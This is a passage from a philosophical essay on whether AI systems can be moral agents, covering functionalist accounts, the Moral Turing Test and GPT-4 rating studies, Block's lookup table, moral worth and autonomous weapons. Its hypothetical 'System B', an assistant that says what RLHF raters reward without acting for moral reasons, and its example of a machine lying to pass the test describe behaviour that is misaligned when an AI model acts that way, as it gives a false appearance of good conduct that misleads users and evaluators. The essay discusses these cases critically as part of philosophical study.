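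The remaining question is whether to call the filter a moral agent anyway. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) classes Floridi and Sanders's view as revisionist because it changes the definition of moral agency so that AI systems can fit. She replies that revisionists should explain why the concept needs changing. That demand is reasonable, because although Floridi and Sanders give engineers a way to identify which system did the damage, someone who asks whether System B is a good agent wants to know more than whether it stayed below a threshold.

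### Degrees of morality

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), place systems on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations, which lets them avoid choosing between admitting the filter and excluding every machine. A gun with a childproof safety catch is low on both scales. It has what Wallach and Allen call operational morality, because its designers have built a value into it but it decides nothing. Full moral agents, such as human adults, are high on both. Functional morality covers the wide range in between. An autopilot has considerable autonomy and little ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may have some sensitivity but almost no autonomy.

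The spam filter ranks low on the second scale because it has no grasp of anything ethical, however independently it runs. Wallach and Allen also claim less than Floridi and Sanders do. Semler points out that they want to develop systems that behave as if they were moral agents, and are not concerned with whether those systems really are. But if engineers measured ethical sensitivity by a system's responses alone, they could not tell the two phone assistants apart.

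A more recent proposal tries to separate such cases. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks what it would take for an AI to have ethics of its own, as opposed to ethics that its designers had imposed on it. Lu sets three conditions and defines each by the role it plays in the system, with no requirement of consciousness:

- Moral reasoning: the AI works out for itself which principles it should follow.
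- Moral intentionality: it intends to do what is right according to those principles.
- Moral reflection: it examines its principles and revises them when it finds inconsistencies.

A driverless car that avoids pedestrians because of a programmed rule does not meet the second condition. A military drone that learns in training to spare field medics, because it loses points for killing them, does not meet the third. Lu says such systems show moral conformity, and a system would own its morality only if its principles came from capacities of this kind.

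Lu argues for these conditions by comparing two game-playing machines. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its win to massive computation and human-supplied rules. After AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, professionals began to study its moves, and many said it had insight into the game. Lu thinks we should likewise credit a machine with its own morality once internal reasoning and reflection explain its conduct better than imposed rules do, especially if it handles new cases well and people learn from it.

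The comparison doesn't support all of Lu's conclusions. AlphaGo and its successors improved largely by learning which moves led to wins, and a win is a kind of reward. If they gained insight into Go that way, it is hard to see why a drone could not gain moral insight from rewards, unless Go and ethics differ in some relevant way. One possible difference is that the rules of Go settle what counts as winning, so a player can have great insight without asking whether winning is worthwhile, whereas Lu expects a moral agent to derive its own principles. But if that difference is relevant, success at Go is poor evidence about moral ownership.

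Lu also says that current language models can't reason morally, because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next word and do not derive the principles they should follow. But predicting the next word does not rule out deriving principles. It describes the model's output and training, and a functionalist has to ask what happens inside the model when it makes the prediction. Zhu and Lazar's finding that models can list most of the considerations philosophers look for suggests that something useful happens there, although listing considerations is not the same as deriving principles from them.

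### Semler's robot and its critics

A more demanding functionalism keeps the usual requirements for moral agency and drops only phenomenal consciousness. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a robot designed to be a moral agent. Its builders can give it any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness, so there is nothing it is like to be the robot. It can still have access consciousness, the ability to use information in memory and reasoning, which Semler thinks a moral agent needs. She argues that the robot could have four capacities necessary for moral agency: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

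Her opponents think that at least one of these requires feeling. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma starts from two widely accepted requirements, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. He thinks that both presuppose consciousness, though neither explicitly includes it. He also argues that it makes sense to praise or punish only beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame.

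Véliz imagines "moral zombies", creatures that act just as human moral agents do but feel nothing. They give to charity and sometimes betray their friends, without any warmth or guilt. Véliz denies that they are moral agents because she thinks only something that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything. In her view, when a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help. The robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like, and its "values" are items on a list with numbers attached.

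Semler begins with action. Using the causal account associated with Davidson, she argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an action need not involve any feeling. For example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country helps explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Similarly, Thea can want a marker for writing on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

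The two sides disagree most about desire, though both appeal to Hume. Véliz follows him in holding that beliefs can't move us to act morally without passions, which she understands as feelings. Semler draws on a modern Humean account that defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. On this account, the robot can want a stranger to be well, and that desire can move it to help. But if desires must be felt, the robot has none, and the first step of Semler's argument fails.

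Defining desires by their function also risks making them too easy to have. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) uses a definition from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in which an agent has states that represent its environment, states that specify how the environment should be, and the capacity to act on any mismatch. Dai suggests that a capable language model arguably qualifies, since it has information in its weights, a goal in the user's prompt and the ability to act by producing text. Semler is stricter and denies that existing AI systems have the mental states that intentional action requires.

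The second capacity Semler requires is having moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents, because they don't yet have concepts such as wrongness. On her view, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

Semler thinks a robot could know enough about pain to see what its obligations were, even though pain looks like a concept it could not have. Semler argues that we already think about other people's pain from the outside. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would not know what pain feels like, but nobody possesses every part of any concept.

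The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that will injure a bystander or a slower one that will injure nobody. He must notice that the bystander would be hurt, count that against the quick route, and be able to change his plans because of it. The last part also requires that he would decide differently if the reasons were different. Véliz thinks a moral agent must feel the pull of such reasons. Semler agrees that feelings help people notice and act on them, but thinks this is only one way to do so. People sometimes reason their way to a decision without feeling much, and fear or self-interest can lead them to the wrong one.

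In Véliz's example, a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to her reason if it has never felt pain. On Semler's account it has, provided that it stepped off because it was hurting her and would have stayed put otherwise. An algorithm that stepped off at the word "hurts" would not meet this condition, because it would also step off if she said that nothing hurts. Véliz similarly describes a program that tries to prevent suffering by preventing tears and so refuses to vaccinate children. This case is a good objection to crude rules, but a designer could also give crude rules to a conscious being.

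The fourth capacity, understanding, requires more than applying the right rule. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. A phone assistant that understood why it should mention the cheaper plan could work out that it should also warn a customer who was about to buy insurance she already had. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

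Véliz's strongest reply is that we can understand pains we have never had only because we have had other pains. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is. Semler doubts that this small core of experience explains our understanding. Mel's ordinary sadness does not let her understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it did. We also cannot imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we understand why it is wrong to hurt one.

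Semler concedes that her examples, such as Mel and people who worry about octopuses, involve conscious people who lack particular experiences, and that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness. So the examples show that moral understanding can reach well beyond experience, but not that it could start without any. She says that she has at least shifted the burden of proof, and that her opponents must explain why only feeling could supply what is missing.

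The example of psychopaths is also inconclusive. Véliz cites them as intelligent people who can report what others think is wrong but cannot appreciate that it is wrong because they lack moral emotions. Semler replies that they may understand morality but lack the motivation to follow it, which would make them moral agents, but bad ones. Their poor self-control could also explain how they behave.

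Semler's answer to the argument about praise is more successful. She thinks a robot that helps a stranger because helping is right deserves credit, even though praise wouldn't make it happy. Deserving praise is different from enjoying it, since a person can deserve praise for a kindness that others discover only after her death. Semler admits that this won't persuade philosophers who think responsibility depends on emotions.

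### Two kinds of functionalist

"Without an inner life" can mean without feelings, or without any inner states that matter to the verdict. Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent requires neither feelings nor such states, though they could choose a level of abstraction that included an assistant's internal states. If they recorded only the customer's situation, the reply and the size of her bill, System A and System B would count as equally good. Brophy's criteria for deployment also cover only observable behaviour.

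Semler drops only the requirement of feeling. Since she defines the capacities by what they do, she has to ask whether the danger of misleading the customer plays a part in producing the reply. In System B, as described, it doesn't, so the assistant is not responding to the moral reason, however often it says the right thing. Semler and Véliz can therefore agree about System B, but they disagree about a machine that has everything System A has except feeling.

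This second kind of functionalist can agree with the critics of output-only assessment without claiming that minds must be biological. In her thesis, Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ and asks whether it would matter to TJ's moral agency if its brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. A functionalist of her kind can answer that it wouldn't, as long as the gummy worms played the role of beliefs, desires and reasons in producing TJ's behavior. It would matter if they only stored a suitable reply to every possible remark, like the machine Block described.

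## The Moral Turing Test and its critics

A functionalist like Semler wants to know what happens inside a machine before calling it a moral agent. But often nobody can look inside, or people disagree about what to look for. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing faced a similar difficulty in asking whether machines can think, and he replaced that question with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game to morality in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000).

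### A test that needs no moral theory

In the Moral Turing Test, a judge talks with a hidden human and a hidden machine only about morality. If judges can't identify the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion. The test is attractive because nobody has to settle what makes an act right. A Kantian and a utilitarian may disagree about why a landlord shouldn't lie to a tenant about damp, but both can discuss the lie with the two parties and guess which one is the machine.

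Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that their proposed conversational test would favor a machine that explains its judgments well. A Kantian might accept that, since Kant thought a good agent must reason in the right way, but a utilitarian cares more about what the machine does. Allen and his colleagues therefore considered a second version, in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of real acts, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. But the judge might then identify the machine because it behaves better than the person. A machine that always hands back extra change, for example, might fail the test because of its honesty.

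In their comparative version, judges say which party in each pair acted less morally instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if they don't choose it more often than the person. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of acts and thinks the machine did worse in 10, the person in 30, and neither in the rest. The machine passes easily, even if its 10 bad acts include leaving a patient untreated and the person's 30 are white lies. Allen, Varner and Zinser noticed that a machine could pass despite such serious wrongs, and they also worried that ordinary human conduct is a low standard. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, agree that people will want robots to do better than humans, and they treat the comparative test as a tool for assessing risk.

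The comparative version loses much of the original's appeal, though, because it brings back the dispute over moral theory. A judge needs a moral view to decide which party acted less morally, whereas she could guess which was the machine without one. If a doctor tells a dying patient the truth and a machine withholds it to spare him distress, a Kantian and a utilitarian may give opposite verdicts. The machine's result therefore depends on who the judges are.

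Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that every version of the test measures the wrong ability. Someone can correctly say that helping a neighbour is good and never help anyone. Thomas and Hussain make the same objection to the version that uses descriptions of acts, because describing an act is not performing it. That seems hasty, since Allen, Varner and Zinser meant acts the parties had really performed. The objection does apply to the conversational version, although talking and acting are hard to separate in a chatbot. System B does both when it tells the customer about the cheaper plan. But an assistant that could also change her contract might recommend the cheaper plan and then sign her up for the expensive one.

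### What judges preferred

The Moral Turing Test remained mostly a thought experiment until language models could write fluently about right and wrong. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) then had people compare human answers with those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and guess which were the machine's. They first asked 68 introductory philosophy students to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers paired one of the best student answers with GPT-4's first answer. They removed phrases like "in my opinion" and limited the length of GPT-4's answers, which still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

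The researchers surveyed 299 US adults and analysed 286 of the responses. Participants compared each pair of answers on ten qualities without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They favoured GPT-4 on seven, including virtue, trustworthiness and intelligence, and showed no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, though not by a huge margin. When participants chose which answer they agreed with more in each of ten pairs, GPT-4 led by an average of 2.1, which is about the same as siding with GPT-4 in six pairs and the student in four.

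The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 71% of the guesses were right, and 80% of participants guessed right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the guessing test. Only seven people had suspected a non-human author before the researchers told them. Afterwards, participants most often mentioned word choice and length as the differences they had noticed. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's answers may also have helped participants identify them, which is the problem that led to the comparative version of the test.

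Participants rated short explanations, often of verdicts that hardly anyone would dispute. In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both condemned the robber, so participants were comparing how well each explained the same conclusion. Condemning robbery also required no sacrifice from GPT-4. Aharoni and colleagues point out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, and they doubt that GPT-4 has moral intelligence.

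In 2025, Danica Dillion and her colleagues published a study that used harder questions and a better-known opponent, comparing advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had given in The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, which covered an early version of the study, reported that 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In a separate study, Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School and his colleagues gave GPT-4 dilemmas from the column that it had not seen. University students, ethics experts and 100 online evaluators found no significant difference in value between its advice and Appiah's.

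The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it was wrong to assume that casual raters are more reliable than Appiah. A quick reader may reject an answer that Appiah reached only after long thought. Terwiesch admitted another difficulty, that a persuasive writer can convince people that his ethical advice is good. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that future researchers match the answers more closely in length, or even have both parties respond with illustrations instead of words.

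Raters' beliefs about who wrote a response may also influence their judgments. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, collected yes-or-no judgments and short justifications from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models on 60 scenarios. They then asked 230 other people to evaluate some of these responses and guess the source of each. Raters preferred the models' responses on personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, and the human responses on non-moral questions, such as when to buy a computer. But they agreed less with responses they believed a machine had written, even when the researchers had shortened the machine's text and added typing errors.

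Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. It may be one, but the raters had to guess the source of each answer, and they may have attributed answers to a machine because they already disagreed with them. Telling raters at random that an answer came from a person or a machine would separate these explanations.

The models in these experiments are long out of date, and some newer evaluations score a model's reasoning as well as its verdicts. But better models would not remove the difficulty with judges, because a test that ends with someone choosing the answer she prefers still measures her preference.

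### Is passing enough?

Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asks whether an AI can act morally, and defends the test as a "good sufficiency test" for this. Passing is enough to show that a machine acts morally, but a machine that fails might act morally too. So it isn't a problem for Bohn that people identified GPT-4 by its word choice, or that a rescue robot might fail because it couldn't hold a conversation.

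The most natural argument that behaving morally is enough is that we judge other people this way. We cannot inspect a colleague's motives directly, so we call her honest because of how she behaves, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm set out this argument before discussing the philosophers who reject it. In their example, we call a woman generous because "she acts out of generosity". But acting out of generosity already involves a motive, which we infer from her actions and from other things we know about people, such as that they usually mind losing money. We know far less about what usually produces a machine's generous words.

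How much a pass should change a judge's mind depends on how likely the machine would have been to pass without moral reasons. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if it acts for moral reasons) / P(pass, if it does not).

Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that the machine acts for moral reasons, and a machine that does so would pass 95% of the time. If the only alternative is a crude program that would pass 1% of the time, a pass raises her confidence to about 99%. If the only alternative is System B, which has learned what raters like and would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises her confidence to only about 51%.

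RLHF makes the second situation more likely, because its raters choose between answers much as judges do in the comparative test. A model trained on many thousands of these choices should do well in the test whatever its reasons are.

Whether passing is enough therefore depends on what "acting morally" means. If it means doing what morality recommends, passing a long and varied test with good judges is strong evidence that an AI acts morally, and most critics could agree with Bohn. But if it means acting for a moral reason, System B is a counterexample, since it could pass such a test because its raters happened to reward the right answers.

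Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written extensively about Turing, responded to Bohn in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), and he replied with the three-page *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). How much support the moral test can draw from Turing's depends partly on what Turing meant his test to show. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* gives three interpretations. On the behaviourist interpretation, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive interpretation, success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates relevant features of a human brain. On Proudfoot's own interpretation, from 2013, a machine thinks if people playing the imitation game react to it as a thinking thing.

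A behaviourist version of the moral test would make passing sufficient by definition. An inductive version would treat passing only as evidence, which could be as weak as it is for System B. Proudfoot's interpretation is about thinking, and it would be hard to extend to morality. A swindler doesn't become honest because everyone he meets reacts to him as honest. One could reply that only the reactions of well-informed and morally sensitive judges count, much as a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in daylight. But someone would have to decide which judges are morally sensitive, and the test was supposed to avoid that kind of dispute.

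### Block's machine

The best-known objection to treating behaviour as sufficient comes from a machine that Ned Block described in 1981. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that would fit into a given length of time. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth, and so on until the time is up.

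In a moral version, a wise and kind woman with unlimited time writes the machine's half of every possible conversation. One day a man, perhaps born after her death, asks whether he should tell his brother that their father has changed his will, and the machine prints what she wrote for that question. The advice is excellent, but the machine hasn't considered the brother or the father. If anyone deserves credit, it is the woman.

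The table would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 20-word inputs is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰,

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. That covers only the judge's first remark, and two remarks of this length would need 10¹⁶⁰ entries. Most of these inputs are nonsense, so the programmers could save space by giving them all one stock reply. This would not save enough. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, ways for her to get through a conversation of 30 turns.

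Block's lookup table is a problem for behaviourism even if the common reply is right that no such machine could exist. Behaviourism is a theory of what intelligence or morality is, so it has to be right about possible machines as well as actual ones. If being moral were only a matter of being disposed to say the right things, the table would be moral. A defender could require that the machine be small enough to build, but that is a condition on how it produces its replies, so she would no longer be judging it by behaviour alone.

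The reply works much better as a point about evidence. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers can't store 10⁹⁰ replies, so if it does well in long conversations that nobody could have predicted, it must be working out its replies in some more general way. A judge can learn this about a machine without looking inside it, if she can ask whatever she likes for long enough. The participants in the GPT-4 experiment saw only answers to ten fixed questions, and a table with ten entries could have supplied all of GPT-4's answers.

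But showing that a machine isn't a lookup table does not show that it acts for moral reasons. System B isn't a lookup table either. It may use a general method, working out what raters would like, and this method need not take up more space than System A's. So even if Block's critics are right that his machine will never exist, a buyer still can't tell from this whether she has System A or System B.

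### Checking the reasoning instead

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, want engineers to verify how a machine reaches its decisions instead of relying on the impression it makes. They argue that a test based on imitation is vulnerable to deception and inadequate reasoning, and that it can reward a system for behaving less well than it could.

A machine might pass the test by lying. If a judge asks both parties about a promise they regretted breaking, a machine that truthfully says it has never made a promise to a friend reveals that it is a machine, while one that invents a friend and a broken promise has a better chance of passing. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that passing is sufficient for acting morally. A machine might also pass despite inadequate reasoning. A hospital robot might give way to patients only because hospital beds are large obstacles,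 and nobody would notice until it failed to give way to a patient on foot. Third, a machine might have to copy human failings to pass. A robot that never forgot an allergy might have to forget one occasionally to seem human. The comparative test avoids the first and third problems, because the machine doesn't have to pass for a person, but it doesn't avoid the second.

Under verification, designers build a system whose reasoning is transparent, includes explicit norms and reliably indicates how it will act. For example, a robot that delivers medicine might contain a rule against handing anything over without a matching prescription. Engineers could then check that none of its possible plans breaks this rule. Judges might learn less from watching a thousand deliveries, because there might have been a valid prescription every time.

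Verification also has limits. Somebody has to choose the norms, so the disagreements that Allen, Varner and Zinser hoped to bypass come back when the robot is designed. Engineers can also verify that a robot follows a rule without showing that the rule suits every case. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm met this second problem when they sketched a robot that would reason with a formal logic of obligation, based on the work of the philosopher Arthur Prior. Prior thought that we could infer our obligations automatically from a complete description of the situation and of the relevant moral rules, but nobody ever has such a description. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that designers must restrict such a robot to a limited domain, and that there will probably always be cases outside that domain where it fails.

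Language models pose a further problem because they don't store their norms as rules that an engineer can read. Arnold and Scheutz were writing about autonomous systems such as social robots, whose designers can choose to represent norms explicitly. System B's developers would first have to find out how it reasons.

Successful verification doesn't establish that a machine acts for moral reasons. The delivery robot may check prescriptions flawlessly without any concern for patients. A hospital could still reasonably prefer the verified robot to one that had only impressed some judges, because the hospital, like the housing office, has to consider the chance of failure under new conditions.

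### Beavers on conscience

Anthony Beavers worries about what people will come to mean by "moral" more than about which machines would pass the test. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* (2011) begins with Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Beavers thinks the meaning of "thinking" has changed over a long period, so that many people now understand it as a kind of computation, separate from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. He doesn't consider his smart phone thoughtful or wise, for example.

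He fears the same could happen to morality. If people accept that a machine is moral because it passes a behavioural test, they may come to see conscience as optional and then define morality without it.

A test doesn't have to have this effect. People could treat the Moral Turing Test as evidence without becoming behaviourists, and still think that morality involves a conscience. But words can change their meaning without anyone arguing for the change, as when people started calling phones smart without first proving that they were intelligent.

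One might also doubt that a machine needs a conscience. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott's distinction between ethical reasoning, which applies moral principles to a case, and ethical decision-making, which involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest. Much of what conscience does for people is help them resolve such conflicts. If a phone assistant has no interests of its own, nothing tempts it to hide the cheaper plan, and it can do its job without a conscience. A human clerk who tells the customer about the plan, even though hiding it would earn a bonus, has to resist a temptation that the assistant doesn't face.

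## The objection that the machine has no moral reasons

A clerk who gives up a bonus to tell a customer about a cheaper plan seems to deserve more credit than one who tells her because the manager is listening. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant makes a similar point about a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. The shopkeeper is honest only because a reputation for fair prices is good for business. Kant says that he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty has no moral worth.

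Kant thinks the shopkeeper acts rightly. The child pays a fair price and has no grounds for complaint. But the shopkeeper's act has no moral worth, which is the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing.

Kant also worries, in the preface, that someone who does the right thing from a non-moral motive does it partly by chance, and that the same motive will sooner or later lead him to do wrong. The shopkeeper would lose his reason to charge fairly if his customers were passing strangers who would never return. But in a town with no passing strangers, he might be fair all his life and still earn no credit. So the complaint about credit doesn't depend on predicting what he will do.

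### What earns credit for a right act

Kant denied moral worth even to people who help others because they enjoy it. Many later philosophers find that too strict, but they disagree about what must motivate the agent instead.

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that he is helping to steal Miss Watson's property and that a decent boy would turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't do it. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, which is what makes helping him right, even if Huck would never put it that way. Julia Markovits defended a general version of this idea in 2010. On her account, an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons why it is right, even if the agent doesn't believe that it is right.

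Paulina Sliwa disagrees. She thinks a right act has moral worth only if the agent knows that it is right and does it out of a concern to do what is right. Huck doesn't know that his act is right, so he earns no credit. Alison Hills thinks knowledge isn't enough and that the agent should understand why the act is right. In her example, a reliable friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If Eleanor then gives up meat, she can earn credit by Sliwa's standard, provided that her friend knows it is wrong and that Eleanor wants to do what is right. She falls short of Hills's standard because she couldn't explain what is wrong with eating meat or work out whether she should also stop wearing leather.

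A phone assistant would have to meet different conditions under each of these accounts. To satisfy Arpaly or Markovits, System A must mention the cheaper plan for the reason that silence would mislead the customer, but it needs no concept of right and wrong. To satisfy Sliwa, it must also know that speaking up is right. It could perhaps get that knowledge from its developers' written principles, as Eleanor got hers from her friend. To satisfy Hills, it would have to understand the point of those principles well enough to apply them to cases they don't mention. System B fails on every account because it is moved by the raters' approval, which isn't what makes it right to tell the customer.

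### Can moral judgment be written down?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this objection to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further instructions from a human operator. They offered two objections intended to hold no matter how much the engineering improved.

The blog post Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets out the argument from codifiability:

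1. A weapon could exercise moral judgment only if someone could codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore, a weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser focus mostly on the second premise. They cite John McDowell, who argued that mechanically applying any set of moral rules, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that struck us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral judgment relies on general principles at all, because a feature that counts against one act may not count against another. For example, being false usually counts against a statement, but not in a card game where everyone has agreed to bluff.

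They don't commit to a view of what moral judgment requires instead. It might be phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts about cases until they fit together. They think a programmed computer couldn't have any of these, and cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

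The first premise is the weak one. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine can learn from examples without anyone writing down the principles it ends up with. Language models learn this way. One could reply that a trained model is a code, since it consists of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. But in that sense a complete physical description of a human brain might be a code too, and McDowell gave no reason to think such a description impossible. He was attacking rules that a person could state and apply mechanically. If "codify" means stating rules of that kind, machines don't need them, and if it covers any program, McDowell's argument doesn't support the second premise.

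Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that they might be wrong, but say that if they are right, their claims "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity". Philosophical Disquisitions replies that claims about what AI can never do tend to be proved wrong.

Even if the argument worked, a weapon without moral judgment might still attack the wrong people less often than a human soldier would. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, from practical mistakes, such as firing a moment too late, and from mistakes in weighing moral considerations. They concede that machines might make far fewer mistakes of the first two kinds. An example in Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks an inappropriate target 20% of the time with a weapon that has no grasp of moral reasons and does so 5% of the time. Over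 200 attacks, the soldier would hit 40 wrong targets and the weapon 10, so anyone who prefers the soldier for his judgment has to accept 30 more wrongful attacks. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant that this objection has some force, but their other argument doesn't depend on the weapon making mistakes.

### Soldiers with bad reasons and soldiers with none

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that something would be wrong even if an autonomous weapon attacked only people whom a soldier could lawfully attack, because the weapon wouldn't kill for the right reasons. They start from just war theory, which traditionally requires a state to go to war with the right intention as well as a just cause. They extend the requirement of right intention to the individual soldier who decides whom to kill.

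They also argue that an intention can change what kind of act someone performs. In their example, quoted in Dombrovszki's *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser then describe two soldiers. One is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country is invaded by a neighbouring state whose people mostly belong to that group, so he joins the army and kills many of them, obeying all the rules of war. The other is a sociopath. He hates nobody and takes no pleasure in killing, but he does not see the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He enlists, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he too obeys all the rules. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that if we would object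 to sending these men to war, we should also object to sending the weapon, which is like the sociopath.

The racist soldier doesn't help the argument much, because his hatred is what disturbs us, and the weapon has none. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later conceded that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, they say, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* goes further, arguing that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are morally preferable to regular troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right one. On this view, a concern about reasons would favour human soldiers only if they always acted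 for the right ones.

Soldiers' imperfect motives are not enough to show that the machine is preferable. Suppose that nine soldiers in ten kill reluctantly and for the right reasons, while the tenth enjoys it. If the machine's reasons are neither good nor bad, someone who prefers it must think that one killing for pleasure matters more than nine killings with proper motives, which may be true but needs an argument.

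The sociopath is a closer match to the weapon because he lacks moral reasons rather than having bad ones. But our unease about him may have sources that don't apply to a weapon. We may doubt that he will follow the rules, even if the example stipulates that he will, and we may worry about his coming home after the war. We also see his indifference to suffering as a failing because we expect human beings to care about it, which nobody expects of a bullet. The comparison supports the objection only if we would still be uneasy after setting these concerns aside.

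Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply, in effect, that a bullet doesn't choose its victim, and they accept an awkward consequence. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. A smarter mine that could recognise and spare civilians would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, so it would face an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary mine. They can still prefer the smarter mine, because they treat the lack of right reasons as a strong consideration that others can outweigh. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that a stronger version of the objection is unsound. On that version, deploying autonomous weapons is impermissible even if they decide as well as people do. The weaker version is easier to defend, but it permits deploying a weapon that saves enough lives.

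The objection could also count against driverless cars, which may have to choose whom to hit. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that cars have a peaceful purpose and will seldom make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki replies that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only accidental killings of other people. But this assumes that killing a legitimate target is unobjectionable whatever the killer's reasons, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser deny that. In any case, their requirement concerns matters of life and death, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that recommends phone plans.

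Skerker and colleagues try to repair the objection by basing it on the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier uses it. On their account, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can appreciate the value of human life. Sending machines to kill them would violate that right, just as sending trained dogs or children would. A soldier who kills out of hatred may still have the capacity, so it no longer matters that machines can't act from hatred. But this repair abandons Kant's complaint about the shopkeeper, which was that he didn't act from duty even though he had the capacity to.

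### Building a machine that has moral reasons

One response to the objection is to build a machine that can act for moral reasons. Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that this would raise serious difficulties whether or not the machine was conscious. Without consciousness, it would probably lack capacities that people rely on in moral decisions, such as empathy. A more fully intelligent machine might have those capacities, but it might also have moral standing, meaning that its own interests would count, and we would have created it to do our bidding.

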